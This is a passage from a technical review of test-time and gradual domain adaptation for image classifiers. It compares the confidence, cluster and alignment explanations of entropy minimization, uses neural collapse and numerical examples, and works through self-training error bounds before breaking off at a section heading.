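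Hu and colleagues also checked whether their rule picks out correct predictions, which is what matters on the confidence view. On the weather corruptions, its F1 score (which combines the share of selected predictions that are correct with the share of correct predictions that are selected) was almost 0.15 higher than SAR's. They credit this with an 8.9-point gain in accuracy, but that gain is for the complete SEVA method, which also has a new loss function. With SEVA's selection rule alone, the vision transformer averaged 60.2% accuracy on these corruptions, slightly less than the 61.4% of the complete SAR method, so better identification of correct predictions was not enough to produce the gain.

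### Adapting without the correct predictions

If correct predictions supervise the others, removing them should eliminate most of the benefit. Press and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise of severity 3. They split the images into an adaptation set and a held-out set for measuring accuracy. Using the true labels, they removed every adaptation image that the model had initially classified correctly, then ran Tent for up to 1,000 steps. In further versions, they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top two guesses, top three, and so on up to the top 50.

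| Images removed before adaptation | Gain in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 12.38 points |
| True class ranked first | 10.50 points |
| True class in the top ten | 7.88 points |

85% of the gain remained when every starting prediction was wrong, and 64% remained when the true class was not in the top ten. The correctly classified images that were removed made up 45% of the data and had an average entropy of 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the full set. The remaining images must have averaged about 3.65, well above EATA's cutoff of 2.76, so EATA would have discarded many of the images that produced most of the gain.

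New normalization statistics probably don't explain this result. Niu and colleagues report 27.6% accuracy for an unadapted ResNet-50 on this noise. Press and colleagues' model started at 45%, which suggests it was already using statistics from the target images. If so, the gains come from the entropy step.

The experiment rules out the strong form of the confidence view, in which the initially correct predictions are necessary. They may still help, since the gain shrank without them. The experiment also doesn't rule out that, after the first few updates, some of the remaining images moved to the right class and their predictions began to supervise the rest.

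Those first updates still had to come from wrong predictions. One reason they might help is that entropy minimization can also raise the scores of classes ranked below the top one. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it pushes the three scores by +0.125, +0.011 and −0.136, so a true class in second place gains slightly. When the model spreads its probability over dozens of classes, even a true class outside the top ten could gain.

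Wrongly classified images may also carry information about where the clusters are. For example, noisy photographs of one breed of dog can lie close together in feature space even if the model assigns all of them to other breeds. But this information doesn't help in the simplest version of the cluster view. In the two-Gaussian example with a shift of +1, removing the correct points leaves almost only members of the left-hand class that lie right of the threshold. These push the threshold left, farther into their own cluster, and accuracy falls. The experiment therefore also counts against the idea that correcting errors requires the correctly classified bulk of a cluster. If clusters explain the result, the explanation has to involve many classes or a change in the features that all classes share. Press and colleagues measured clustering only on complete test sets, so their data don't settle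 this.

They found a similar pattern when they removed images by entropy. Tent lost little of its gain when many of the low-entropy images were removed. This seems to conflict with the sorting experiment behind EATA, which used the same noise at the same severity. The two results are compatible if low-entropy images are more useful on average but other images can largely replace them. The experiments also measured different things, since EATA's test images included those used for adaptation. Both experiments cover only one corruption at moderate severity.

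### Entropy within a single image

Related methods apply the confidence view to parts of one image. The model CLIP matches images to written descriptions, so it can classify images into any set of named classes. To make CLIP more robust, some methods take 64 random crops of a test image, keep the crops whose predictions have the lowest entropy, and average those predictions. Some then take a gradient step to lower the entropy of the average.

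Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, measured how much each stage contributes. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, selecting views raised accuracy by 18.94 points, while the gradient step changed it by −0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. They then measured how well entropy separates correct views from wrong ones, using the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct view of an image ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Over all images the AUC was 0.788, in line with Wang and colleagues' plot.

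Choosing views better can help only when the averaged prediction is wrong and at least one view is right. Such cases made up between 49% and 73% of all errors, and the AUC on them was 0.503. This AUC could have been an artifact, because selecting images whose averaged prediction is wrong might favor those whose confident views are wrong together. To rule this out, Sukumar and Thayasiyam used half of each image's views to identify these errors and the other half to compute the AUC. With a second image encoder, the AUC was 0.501.

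On these errors, selection by entropy reached an accuracy of 20.15%, compared with 17.17% for random selection and 84.03% for a selector that knew the true label. Selection by entropy thus achieved less than a twentieth of the possible improvement over random selection. One reason is that entropy does not depend on which class a prediction favors, so a small crop of the background can produce a confident prediction for the wrong class.

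These results concern crops of a single image, and Sukumar and Thayasiyam exclude adaptation over batches from their conclusions. Their test didn't involve the disputed mechanism in batch adaptation, in which some images change the predictions for others through shared parameters. But their audit shows that a strong overall link between entropy and error can disappear in the cases that need correcting. Wang and colleagues' plot can't rule out the same problem for Tent, because it pools all predictions.

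### Where the confidence and cluster views disagree

The confidence and cluster views often imply the same outcome, because confident inputs tend to lie deep inside clusters. They differ when confident predictions are right but there is no gap between the classes. In Bar and colleagues' example without a shift, the classes overlap and the threshold starts in the best place. Lower entropy always goes with lower error, and predictions for features two units from the threshold are right 98% of the time. Entropy minimization still led to collapse, which the cluster view predicts but the confidence view gives no reason to expect.

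Dropping uncertain inputs would not prevent this collapse. Once the threshold has drifted slightly to the right of the density peak, more features lie to its left than to its right at every distance. The inputs that pass an entropy filter therefore still push the threshold to the right.

The views also differ on how strict selection should be. If confident predictions are the source of supervision, stricter selection should make each update more reliable, and the only drawback is having fewer inputs. The two-Gaussian example with centers at −1 and 3 shows how stricter selection can instead make the updates worse. With all inputs, the decision threshold moves from 0 into the gap at 1. If selection keeps only features more than two units from the threshold, about 99.9% of the retained predictions are correct. But at every retained distance, more of the inputs lie on the right than on the left,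 so together they push the threshold left, away from the gap. Selection has removed the moderately confident inputs between the threshold and the left-hand cluster's center, which had been pushing the threshold right.

EATA became less accurate when Niu and colleagues lowered its entropy threshold below 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of classes. They attribute this to too few inputs being left, an explanation that fits either view. To tell the views apart, an experiment would have to make selection stricter while keeping the number and total weight of the selected inputs constant.

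## The alignment view: the shift displaces all features relative to a fixed classifier

In the two-Gaussian example with a shift of +2.5, entropy minimization raised the error from 34.6% to 50%. A much simpler correction is to subtract the average feature, 2.5, from every feature. This moves the class centers back to −2 and 2, so the original threshold again gives an error of 2.3%.

On the alignment view, much of the damage from real shifts comes from adding the same vector d to every feature vector. This changes the score of class c by w_c·d for every input, where w_c is the classifier's weight vector for that class. Subtracting d from the features removes these changes, even if there is no gap between the classes or the predictions are wrong.

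Entropy minimization can make the same correction indirectly, because the shift parameters β in Tent's normalization layers can cancel a displacement. But it will do so only if moving the features back also makes the predictions more confident. In the example, this holds after a shift of +1 but not +2.5.

### Neural collapse

The argument for a shared displacement draws on neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. If training continues long after a network classifies its training data almost perfectly, the features and the head approach a regular arrangement:

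1. The features of each class gather at the class mean.
2. The class means lie at equal distances from the overall mean and at equal angles to each other. With C classes, the cosine of each angle is −1/(C − 1). Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and with 1,000 classes the directions are almost perpendicular.
3. Each class's weight vector in the head points in the same direction as its class mean, measured from the overall mean.
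4. The head predicts the class with the nearest mean.

For networks trained with the usual classification loss, weight regularization and equally frequent classes, theory also predicts that the overall mean is at the origin and the offsets b_c are zero. The predicted class is then the one whose weight vector makes the smallest angle with the feature vector, and the length of the feature vector affects only the confidence.

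Both the cluster view and the alignment view can start from neural collapse, which implies one tight cluster per class on the source data and a known position for each cluster relative to the head. Real networks only approach this state. For the vision transformer ViT-Base, *NEO* reports a within-class variability of 0.51 (complete collapse would give 0) and an agreement of 0.92 between the head and the nearest-mean rule (complete collapse would give 1).

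### Splitting the shift into parts

*NEO* measures how much of a corruption's effect on the features is shared. Let x be a clean image of class c and x′ its corrupted copy. The features of the copy are

h(x′) = h(x) + Δ_G + Δ_c + δ

The global shift Δ_G is the difference between the mean of all corrupted features and the mean of all clean ones. The class shift Δ_c is the further movement of the mean of class c, and δ is the remainder for the individual image. The table gives the average cosine between clean and corrupted features for 50,000 images with Gaussian noise of severity 5, after subtracting different parts of the shift:

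| Subtracted from the corrupted features | Average cosine with the clean features |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.44 |
| Global shift | 0.51 |
| Global shift and class shift | 0.64 |
| Mean of the corrupted features | 0.49 |

Most of the improvement comes from removing the global shift. Computing this shift requires clean copies of the images, and computing the class shift also requires labels. The mean of the corrupted features requires neither, and subtracting it works almost as well. This is expected if the clean features are centered at the origin, because the corrupted mean then equals the global shift.

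However, the cosines overstate how much the displacement harms classification. Under complete neural collapse, the head would misclassify a feature vector that had a cosine of −0.44 with its clean counterpart. Yet the model classified 57.0% of images with Gaussian noise correctly, and subtracting the mean raised this only to 57.7%. The cosine weights all directions in feature space equally, but a displacement changes predictions only if it changes some class scores more than others. Much of the displacement under noise probably changes all class scores by similar amounts.

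### Accuracy after subtracting one vector

Subtracting the mean raised ViT-Base's average accuracy over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2% after 64 images, with no entropy loss or gradient steps. Using 512 images gave the same accuracy. Tent reached 56.3% with 512 images, but at 64 images per batch it made only eight updates. The comparison therefore shows that centering is faster, but it doesn't show that entropy minimization would gain less in a longer run.

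Almost half of the average gain from centering came from one corruption, reduced contrast, where centering raised accuracy from 32.6% to 58.2% and Tent reached 36.9%. Without this corruption, the average gain would have been 2.0 points. Reducing contrast also had an unusually concentrated effect on the features. For 95% of images, the dimension that changed most belonged to a set of fewer than 20 out of 768. A shared displacement thus explains this corruption well but explains much less of the damage from noise.

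In another experiment, estimating the mean from 50 images of a single class raised accuracy on the other 999 classes by more than three points. This supports the idea that the classes share the displacement, but the test leaves out the class whose accuracy is most likely to fall. That class's mean includes its own position as well as the displacement, so subtracting the mean lowers the class's scores for every input. Under neural collapse with 1,000 classes, the subtraction has a small and nearly equal effect on the other classes. With two classes, it would put the boundary through the center of the class that supplied the images.

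Centering helped a ResNet-50 less, raising its accuracy from 23.7% to 25.7%, while Tent reached 32.1%. Combining centering with new normalization statistics gave 31.5%, so most of Tent's advantage came from the statistics. The new statistics also correct displacements, but they do so throughout the network. The small gain from centering alone is therefore evidence against explaining the shift as a single displacement at the last layer, but not against the alignment view in general.

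### Aligning features with the head's weights

Two later methods train the network to bring its features closer to the head's weight vectors. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the distance between each image's features and each class's weight vector, after scaling both to length one:

d_j = ‖h/‖h‖ − w_j/‖w_j‖‖

The features of misclassified images lay far from the weight vector of their true class and closer to that of a wrong class. The gap between the two distances widened as corruption became more severe. Chen and colleagues conclude that this misalignment causes the loss of accuracy. But if the weight vectors have similar lengths and the offsets are small, a classifier errs exactly when the features are closer in angle to a wrong class's weight vector. The measured misalignment therefore mostly follows from the images being misclassified.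 It also doesn't show that the features of all classes moved in the same direction.

Their method, NCTTA, chooses one or more target classes for each image by combining these distances with the predicted probabilities. It then pulls the features toward the targets' weight vectors and away from those of the other classes. If the only target is the predicted class, this is self-training with cosines in place of class scores. Unlike the pull from entropy minimization, this pull doesn't fade once a prediction is confident. With 1,000 classes, this loss gives the target a probability of only 0.3% even when its cosine is 1 and all the others are 0, so the method keeps pulling until the directions match.

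Chen and colleagues tested the entropy and alignment losses separately and together on ImageNet-C at severity 5. They repeated the comparison after adding an entropy threshold and weights that favor confident, well-aligned images. The unadapted vision transformer was 38.9% accurate.

| Loss | Without selection and weighting | With selection and weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy only | 51.1% | 53.2% |
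| Alignment only | 53.2% | 54.0% |
| Both | 54.8% | 66.5% |

Without selection and weighting, the entropy and alignment losses seem to be close substitutes. Either one alone gives most of the combined gain, as expected if entropy minimization is an indirect form of alignment. But with selection and weighting, adding entropy to alignment raises accuracy by 12.5 points, which suggests that entropy contributes something else. The size of this effect is uncertain because adding a loss also makes the updates larger, which the ablation doesn't control for. Much of NCTTA's lead over Tent also comes from avoiding failures. In the main comparison, 45% of the lead comes from snow and frost, the two corruptions on which Tent fell below the unadapted model.

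In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) also start from the idea that a corruption moves the features while the head's decision regions stay fixed, but they object to measuring alignment from the origin with the raw weight vectors. In their ResNet-50, the weight vectors share a component that makes up 81% of a vector's length and raises all class scores equally. Of the 2,048 feature dimensions, 1,049 have no effect on the predicted probabilities. The features are also never negative, so the origin lies at a corner of the region they occupy. Subtracting the full target mean, as NEO does, can therefore remove more than the displacement.

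Their method, OriTTA, fixes the targets before it receives any test data:

1. For each class, it changes random pixels until the source model confidently assigns the image to that class.
2. It chooses a new origin close to the average features of these synthetic images, at a point where the class scores are nearly tied.
3. From this origin, it places an ideal point for each class in the direction of the class's weight vector, after removing the component that all weight vectors share.
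4. During adaptation, it updates the normalization scales and shifts to bring features closer to the direction of their predicted class, but only for images whose features are already near that class's ideal point.
5. It also stores one recent image per predicted class and regularly pulls the stored images' features toward the ideal points.

OriTTA uses entropy only to decide which images to store, so it has no entropy loss to ablate. When a ResNet-50 adapted to one ImageNet-C image at a time, OriTTA averaged 49.6%, compared with 24.1% for Tent. In 100 runs on fog, Tent collapsed every time and OriTTA never did. With a vision transformer, OriTTA beat the best entropy-based method by only 0.6 points.

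These results show that a method can correct many errors without minimizing entropy, but they are weaker evidence that undoing a shared displacement is enough. In an ablation with images arriving class by class, the full method reached 49.0%. Removing the loss that pulls features toward the direction of their predicted class lowered the result by 13.9 points, while removing the pull on stored images lowered it by 0.8. The most important loss is thus a form of self-training that depends on the predictions being right. The alignment view contributes the choice of targets. Measuring from the ordinary origin instead of the new one lowered the result on CIFAR-100-C by 2.0 points.

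### When class frequencies also change

The mean of the features depends on how common each class is, as well as on where the classes lie. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (Jang and Chung, 2024) works out the consequences for four Gaussian classes. The class means are the corners of a rectangle, (d, βd), (−d, βd), (d, −βd) and (−d, −βd), with β > 1. The classes are equally common in training, so the best decision boundaries are the two axes. At test time, all four classes shift by Δ, and their frequencies become p, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 − p.

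If p is 1/4, subtracting the mean removes Δ exactly. If p is larger, the mean moves toward the first class, to Δ + (2p − 1/2)(d, βd). Centering then leaves the first class at (3/2 − 2p)(d, βd), closer to both boundaries than it was in training.

For example, with d = 2, β = 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, raising p from 0.25 to 0.45 lowers accuracy on the first class from 97.6% to 85.3%. The classifier assigns most of the newly misclassified points to the nearest class, and the overall error rises from 2.4% to 10.5%. The most common class loses the most accuracy, even though the classes are as far apart as before.

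Jang and Chung found the same pattern with new normalization statistics on CIFAR-10-C. They made the most common class up to 100 times as frequent as the rarest:

| Ratio of most to least common class | No adaptation | New statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 85.2% | 86.3% |
| 10 | 71.3% | 79.0% | 82.9% |
| 100 | 71.4% | 67.0% | 70.4% |

At a ratio of 100, re-estimating the statistics hurt more than it helped. The confusion between classes was similar for different corruptions and for clean images, which suggests that the class frequencies were the cause.

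Much of this damage was reversible. Jang and Chung trained a small network on labeled source data to detect changes in class frequencies and adjust the class scores with a linear map and an offset. At a ratio of 100, this raised the accuracy with new statistics from 67.0% to 85.1%, so the features must still have contained most of the information needed to tell the classes apart.

Input order can cause the same problem even if the classes are equally frequent overall. Hwang and colleagues point out that if images arrive class by class, NEO's running mean partly tracks the current class. NEO's success with images from a single class doesn't contradict this, since that test had 1,000 classes and measured accuracy only on the other 999.

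### Where the alignment and cluster views differ

Both views assume that the classes remain distinguishable after the shift, which linear probes can test directly. They differ on whether entropy minimization corrects errors by moving the boundary into a gap in the target data or by moving the features back to the position the head was trained on.

One-dimensional examples separate the two. The table assumes a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold that starts at 0:

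| Class centers | Class frequencies | Error without adaptation | After entropy minimization | After centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 3 | Equal | 8.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 and 4.5 | Equal | 34.6% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 0 and 2 | Equal | 26% | 50% | 16% |
| −1 and 3 | 10% and 90% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 31% |

In the last case, the mean is 2.6, so centering moves the larger class almost onto the threshold. Entropy minimization with a steep classifier instead moves the threshold to about 0.25, where the density between the clusters is lowest. It works without the class frequencies as long as the gap remains and the threshold starts between the two cluster centers.

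Jang and Chung's results on CIFAR-10-C fit this contrast. Tent's entropy step raised accuracy by 1.1 points over new statistics alone when the classes were equally frequent, but by 3.9 and 3.4 points at imbalance ratios of 10 and 100. It seems to have repaired some of the errors the misplaced mean caused. On CIFAR-100-C, however, the entropy step lowered accuracy from 29.1% to 25.4% when about two thirds of the images in each part of the stream came from one class.

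In Wang and colleagues' plots, Tent moved the features away from the clean ones, which also counts against treating entropy minimization as only an indirect form of alignment. In long runs, the features can drift much farther.

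## The gradual view: a large shift can be crossed only in small steps

In the two-Gaussian example, a shift of +2.5 kept the clusters apart but left both centers to the right of the threshold, and entropy minimization ended in collapse. Entropy minimization avoids this collapse if the same shift comes in five steps of 0.5 and the classifier adapts after each one. Each step leaves the threshold 0.5 to the left of the midpoint between the clusters, which raises the error from 2.3% to 3.7%. Entropy minimization then moves the threshold to the midpoint, and the error returns to 2.3%. The error is therefore still 2.3% after all five steps, compared with 50% after a single jump.

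Errors don't build up here because each update moves the threshold to the midpoint between the two centers from any starting point between them. The steps don't have to be very small either. With two steps of 1.25, the error would rise to 11.4% before each update, but the update would bring it back down to 2.3%.

On the gradual view, a classifier can adapt to a large shift only through a series of small ones. After each small shift, most pseudo-labels are still correct, so the classifier can train on them and adapt before the next shift.

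### Intact clusters with swapped labels

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which adapting directly to the target cannot work. Each class is a single point in two dimensions:

| Domain | Positive class | Negative class |
|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Intermediate | (1, 1/3) | (−1, −1/3) |
| Target | (1, −1/3) | (−1, 1/3) |

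The source classifier predicts the positive class when the second coordinate is positive. It classifies every source and intermediate input correctly but misclassifies every target input. Self-training on the target fits these wrong labels perfectly.

The target classes are still far apart, and the boundary runs through the gap between them, so the classifier can lower entropy without changing any label. Centering doesn't help either, since the mean is zero in all three domains. The intermediate domain supplies the missing information about which cluster belongs to which class. If the classifier first trains on its correct predictions there, it can learn to rely on the first coordinate, which separates the classes in every domain.

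### Margin, ramp loss and the size of a step

To turn this idea into a guarantee, Kumar and colleagues need a classifier that stays right when its inputs move a little. They study linear classifiers with the score w·x + b, where the length of the weight vector w is at most R. The true label y is +1 or −1, and the signed score m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is right.

An input's distance from the decision boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by the length of w. An input with a signed score of at least 1 is therefore on the correct side of the boundary, at a distance of at least 1/R. This distance is the margin. If every input has this margin and moves less than 1/R, every prediction stays correct.

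The ramp loss measures how far a classifier falls short of this:

r(m) = min(max(1 − m, 0), 1)

The ramp loss is 0 for a signed score of 1 or more, rises linearly to 1 as the score falls to 0, and stays at 1 for all wrong predictions. The average loss L_r(θ, P) of a classifier θ on data from a distribution P is therefore at least the classifier's error rate. The cap at 1 limits the influence of any one mislabeled input.

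The size of a step is the Wasserstein-infinity distance. This is the smallest distance ε such that one distribution can turn into the other without any input moving farther than ε:

W∞(P, Q) = inf_f sup_x ‖f(x) − x‖

Here f ranges over all maps that turn P into Q. Kumar and colleagues compute the distance for each class separately and define ρ as the larger of the two distances. In the two-Gaussian example, a shift of 0.5 gives ρ = 0.5.

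### The guarantee for one step

Suppose a classifier θ has been trained on P, and the data then shift to Q. Self-training labels n inputs from Q with θ's own predictions and fits a new classifier θ′ to these pseudo-labels by minimizing the ramp loss. The theorem requires ρ to be smaller than the margin 1/R and the class frequencies to stay the same. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L_r(θ′, Q) ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) · L_r(θ, P) + α* + (4BR + √(2 log(2/δ)))/√n

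The first term is the old classifier's loss before the shift, multiplied by a factor that grows as the step approaches the margin. The second, α*, is the lowest loss on Q, measured with the true labels, that any classifier with weights of length at most R could reach. The last term is the sampling error, which disappears with unlimited data. In that term, B² is an upper limit on the average squared length of the inputs.

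The proof has three steps:

1. *Few pseudo-labels are wrong.* Moving an input by at most ρ changes its score by at most ρR. Only inputs with a signed score of ρR or less before the shift can therefore be misclassified after it. Each of these already had a ramp loss of at least 1 − ρR, so they make up at most a fraction β = L_r(θ, P)/(1 − ρR) of the data.
2. *Some classifier fits the pseudo-labels well.* The best classifier for Q has a loss of α* on the true labels. Replacing a fraction β of the labels raises its loss by at most β, because no input can contribute more than 1. Self-training therefore finds a classifier with a loss of at most α* + β on the pseudo-labels, plus sampling error.
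3. *This classifier also fits the true labels.* Changing the wrong pseudo-labels back to the true ones adds at most another β.

The total is α* + 2β plus sampling error. The factor 2/(1 − ρR) has a 2 in the numerator because wrong pseudo-labels both mislead the training and hide mistakes in the trained model. The factor is 4 for a step of half the margin and about 2 even for a tiny step.

This is a worst-case guarantee and can be very loose. With R = 1, the source classifier in the two-Gaussian example has an error of 2.3% but a ramp loss of 7.5%, because many correctly classified inputs lie within the margin. After one step of 0.5, the guaranteed limit on the loss is 37%. After two steps, the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Yet self-training once after each step works well here. The threshold lags slightly behind the midpoint, and the error after five steps is 2.7%.

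### How errors can grow exponentially

Applying the theorem T times gives a limit on the final loss. If the source classifier has a loss of α₀, and α₀ is at least as large as α* in every domain, then

L_r(θ_T, P_T) ≤ (2/(1 − ρR))^(T+1) · (α₀ + (4BR + √(2 log(2T/δ)))/√n)

With unlimited data and perfectly separable classes, a classifier that starts with zero loss stays at zero. Otherwise, the upper bound on the loss grows exponentially with the number of steps. For five steps of half the margin each, the bound multiplies the starting loss by 4⁶ = 4,096, so it is informative only if the starting loss is below about 0.024%.

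Kumar and colleagues construct an example in which the growth occurs. The version here changes some of their positions but keeps the idea. Let R = 1, and let half of all inputs belong to the negative class and stay at −10. The positive class begins with 1% of all inputs at −0.5 and 49% at 1, so a threshold at 0 misclassifies 1% of inputs.

In each pair of steps, a group of positive inputs moves from 1 to 0.4 and then to −0.5. The group is 80% as large as the set of inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. At 0.4 its pseudo-labels are still right, but its signed scores have fallen below 1. Moving the threshold left by 0.6 would restore the margin, but it would also put the inputs at −0.5 on the positive side, while their pseudo-labels are wrongly negative. For each input at −0.5, the move would remove 0.48 units of loss and add 0.50, so the threshold stays at 0 and the group crosses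 it in the next step.

The error grows by a factor of 1.8 every two steps, from 1% to 18.9% after ten. All this time, a threshold at −5 would classify every input correctly. (In the original construction, the stops are at 0.5 and −0.1. Self-training would then move the threshold past the misclassified inputs and correct them, which is why the positions need adjusting.)

The positive class in this example splits into two clusters, and the threshold lies in the gap between them. In the two-Gaussian example, each class stays in one cluster and the error doesn't grow. Errors can therefore accumulate even when the steps are small, if a class doesn't move as a whole.

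Even without any shift, self-training can nearly double the loss in one round, but Kumar and colleagues prove that after T rounds the loss is at most (T + 1)α₀. The loss grows more slowly than repeated doubling because only inputs near the boundary can mislead the training, and repeated self-training on the same distribution doesn't increase their total loss. A continuing shift, however, can keep bringing new inputs to the boundary.

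### Why regularization and hard labels matter even with unlimited data

In ordinary supervised learning, regularization mainly keeps a model from fitting noise in a small sample, so it matters less as the data grow. In gradual self-training, the limit on the length of w has a different purpose. A classifier's predictions always match its own pseudo-labels, so without the limit it could reduce the loss by multiplying all its scores by a large number, which changes no predictions.

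In the two-dimensional example, the source weights (0, 1) give every input in the intermediate domain a signed score of 1/3. Without a limit on the size of the weights, self-training can triple them to (0, 3), which brings the loss to zero but leaves the boundary where it was. The classifier then gets every target input wrong. With a limit of R = 1, self-training can reach zero loss only by turning the boundary, for example with weights of (1, 0). At zero loss, every input lies at least one unit from the boundary. The shift to the target domain moves inputs by only 2/3, so every solution with zero loss also classifies the target correctly.

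Self-training can also stall if it uses soft pseudo-labels, the predicted probabilities themselves. Suppose the old classifier gives an input a 0.8 probability of being positive. If the new classifier gives it probability p′, the loss on that input is −0.8 log p′ − 0.2 log(1 − p′), which is lowest at p′ = 0.8. The old classifier is therefore already a best fit to its own soft labels, and more data won't change that. Hard labels replace 0.8 with 1, so training can move the boundary to reduce the loss, provided the limit on the weights prevents it from just scaling them up instead.

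The guarantee also requires the cap on the ramp loss. The more common hinge loss, max(1 − m, 0), has no upper limit, so a few distant inputs with wrong labels can outweigh all the others. Kumar and colleagues construct a case with an arbitrarily small starting loss in which self-training with the hinge loss misclassifies every input after two steps, even though a single classifier could classify every input correctly throughout. They add that the hinge loss tends to work better in practice because it is easier to minimize.

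### Gaussian classes: following the best classifier exactly

Stronger assumptions about the data can prevent errors from accumulating. Kumar and colleagues also analyze two equally frequent Gaussian classes in any number of dimensions, with centers at μ_t and −μ_t and the same spread σ_t in every direction. They center the data at the origin in each domain, so the classifier needs no offset and only its direction has to be learned. The best direction is μ_t/‖μ_t‖, which points from one class center to the other.

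Instead of fitting pseudo-labels, they study the unlabeled objective

U(w) = E[φ(|w·x|)]

where φ is any continuous function that never increases and strictly decreases between 0 and 1. Earlier work had shown that self-training never increases such an objective. At each step, the new w is the minimizer of U among vectors of length at most 1 that lie within a distance of 1/2 of the old one.

The theorem has two main conditions. The source direction must lie within 1/4 of the best one, or about 14 degrees for a vector of length 1. The class centers must always be at least B from the origin (this B is unrelated to the one in the sampling term), and each may move by at most B/4 per step. If the theorem's conditions hold and unlabeled data is unlimited, the classifier recovers the best direction exactly after every step.

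For a w of length 1, the values w·x follow two Gaussians centered at w·μ and −w·μ. The closer w points toward μ, the farther these centers lie from zero and the lower U becomes. U therefore has two equally good minima among vectors of length 1: the best direction and its opposite, which swaps all the labels. We can't tell which is correct from unlabeled data alone. Small steps solve this problem because the best direction turns by at most about 14 degrees at each step, so the correct minimum is always the closer one. The two classes could even trade places over 13 steps, and the classifier would still track them.

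The theorem doesn't require a low-density gap between the classes. They may overlap so much that their combined density has a single peak, as in the example that Bar and colleagues used to demonstrate collapse. In that example the offset drifted away, but here centering fixes it, so collapse can't happen. The theorem does require the equal spread in all directions, because if the data varied much more along some direction unrelated to the classes, the scores along that direction could be larger and U lower.

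### Bounds that grow in a straight line

An exponential guarantee is discouraging for anyone who has many intermediate domains. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replace the repeated multiplication with a sum:

ε_T(h_T) ≤ ε_0(h_0) + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

Here ε_t is the loss on domain t, h_t is the classifier after step t, and Δ is the average distance between consecutive domains. The O hides constants and the Õ also hides logarithmic factors. The result needs weaker assumptions as well:

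| | Kumar and colleagues | Wang, Li and Zhao |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Linear, with weights of limited length | Any whose output changes at a limited rate, including neural networks |
| Loss | Ramp loss | Any that changes at a limited rate |
| Distance | Largest movement needed within a class | Average movement of inputs and labels |
| Limit on each step | Smaller than the margin | None |
| Growth with the number of steps | Exponential | Linear |

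The change of distance matters when a few inputs move far. If one input in a thousand moves by 1 and the rest don't move, the Wasserstein-infinity distance can be 1, while the average movement is 0.001. Wang, Li and Zhao allow any Wasserstein-p distance, which averages the p-th power of the movement and then takes the p-th root.

The proof combines two facts. When the data shift, the loss of any fixed classifier changes by at most a constant times the distance they move. When the classifier then trains on its own pseudo-labels, its loss changes only by sampling error. The second fact relies on the new classifier agreeing with the old one on every input in the sample, which is possible because the old one produced the labels.

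If self-training reproduces the old predictions, it corrects nothing. A source classifier that never adapts has a similar error bound, ε_0 plus a constant times TΔ, without any sampling error from pseudo-labels. The linear bound therefore limits the harm gradual self-training can do, but gives no reason to expect it to do better than not adapting. The older theorem does give a reason, because retraining restores the margin after each step.

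Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound with the same limitation. The target loss is at most the sum of the source loss, a constant times the total length of the path in feature space, and the lowest combined loss that a single classifier can have on source and target. The bound applies to any classifier, adapted or not. Their method learns how features move between neighboring domains and uses labeled source data throughout.

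*Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Saberi, Najafi and colleagues, 2024) examines which kinds of data make errors accumulate. Its method assumes that every domain belongs to a known family of distributions, such as pairs of Gaussians. After each step, it trains a classifier to do well on the worst-case distribution in that family near the current pseudo-labeled data.

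The function g(η) is an upper limit on the loss of the best such classifier when the worst member may be up to a distance η away. After one step, a loss of u becomes at most g(2λu + η), where λ is the weight of a changed label in the distance. If g has a slope of 1/(2λ) or more, this limit can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the slope is at most 1/(3λ), each step carries over at most two thirds of the previous loss, so the total stays bounded for any number of steps.

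If every distribution in the family has well-separated class clusters and some classifier separates them with a margin, g is zero for small distances, so errors do not accumulate when the steps are short enough. For two Gaussians with centers at least L from the origin, Saberi and colleagues prove that the error never exceeds exp(−L²/(18σ²)) if each step is at most L/3. This guarantee is strong only for widely separated classes. The bound is 0.4% for L = 10σ but 80% for L = 2σ, where the best possible error is 2.3%. The guarantee also applies to their method, which is given the family in advance, and not to plain self-training.

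### The best number of steps

In *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a trade-off in how finely to divide the path between a fixed source and target. Each additional round of pseudo-labeling adds some error, but each additional domain supplies n more inputs. They also show that the path length TΔ can't be smaller than the direct distance D from source to target, and that it equals D only if the intermediate domains lie in order along a shortest path. They recommend spacing the domains evenly along that path.

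In the linear bound, the T/√n term represents the cost of additional rounds and the 1/√(nT) term the benefit of more data. Wang, Li and Zhao minimize the sum and obtain a best number of steps of

T* = max{D/Δ_max, Õ((1 + Δ_max√n)^(−2/3))}

where Δ_max is the largest average step allowed. Without the hidden logarithmic factors, the second quantity is never more than about 1. The formula then reduces to D/Δ_max, or as few steps as the limit on their size permits. Since TΔ equals D for any even division of a shortest path, nothing else in the bound favors small steps. The logarithmic factors can shift the balance toward more steps, but only where the guarantee is empty. For a three-layer network and a single step with 2,000 inputs, the term that favors more steps is about 27 before its unknown constant, and an error rate can't exceed 1.

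The exponential bound explains more clearly why an intermediate number of steps is best. With a total shift of 2.5 and a margin of 1, taking three steps uses up 83% of the margin at each step and gives a loss multiplier of 20,736. The multiplier falls to 4,315 with four steps and 4,096 with five, then rises to 5,569 with six. Too few steps make each one long enough to move too many inputs across the boundary, while too many repeat the doubling too often. The multipliers are far too large to predict real errors, but they reflect both effects.

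### From self-training to entropy minimization

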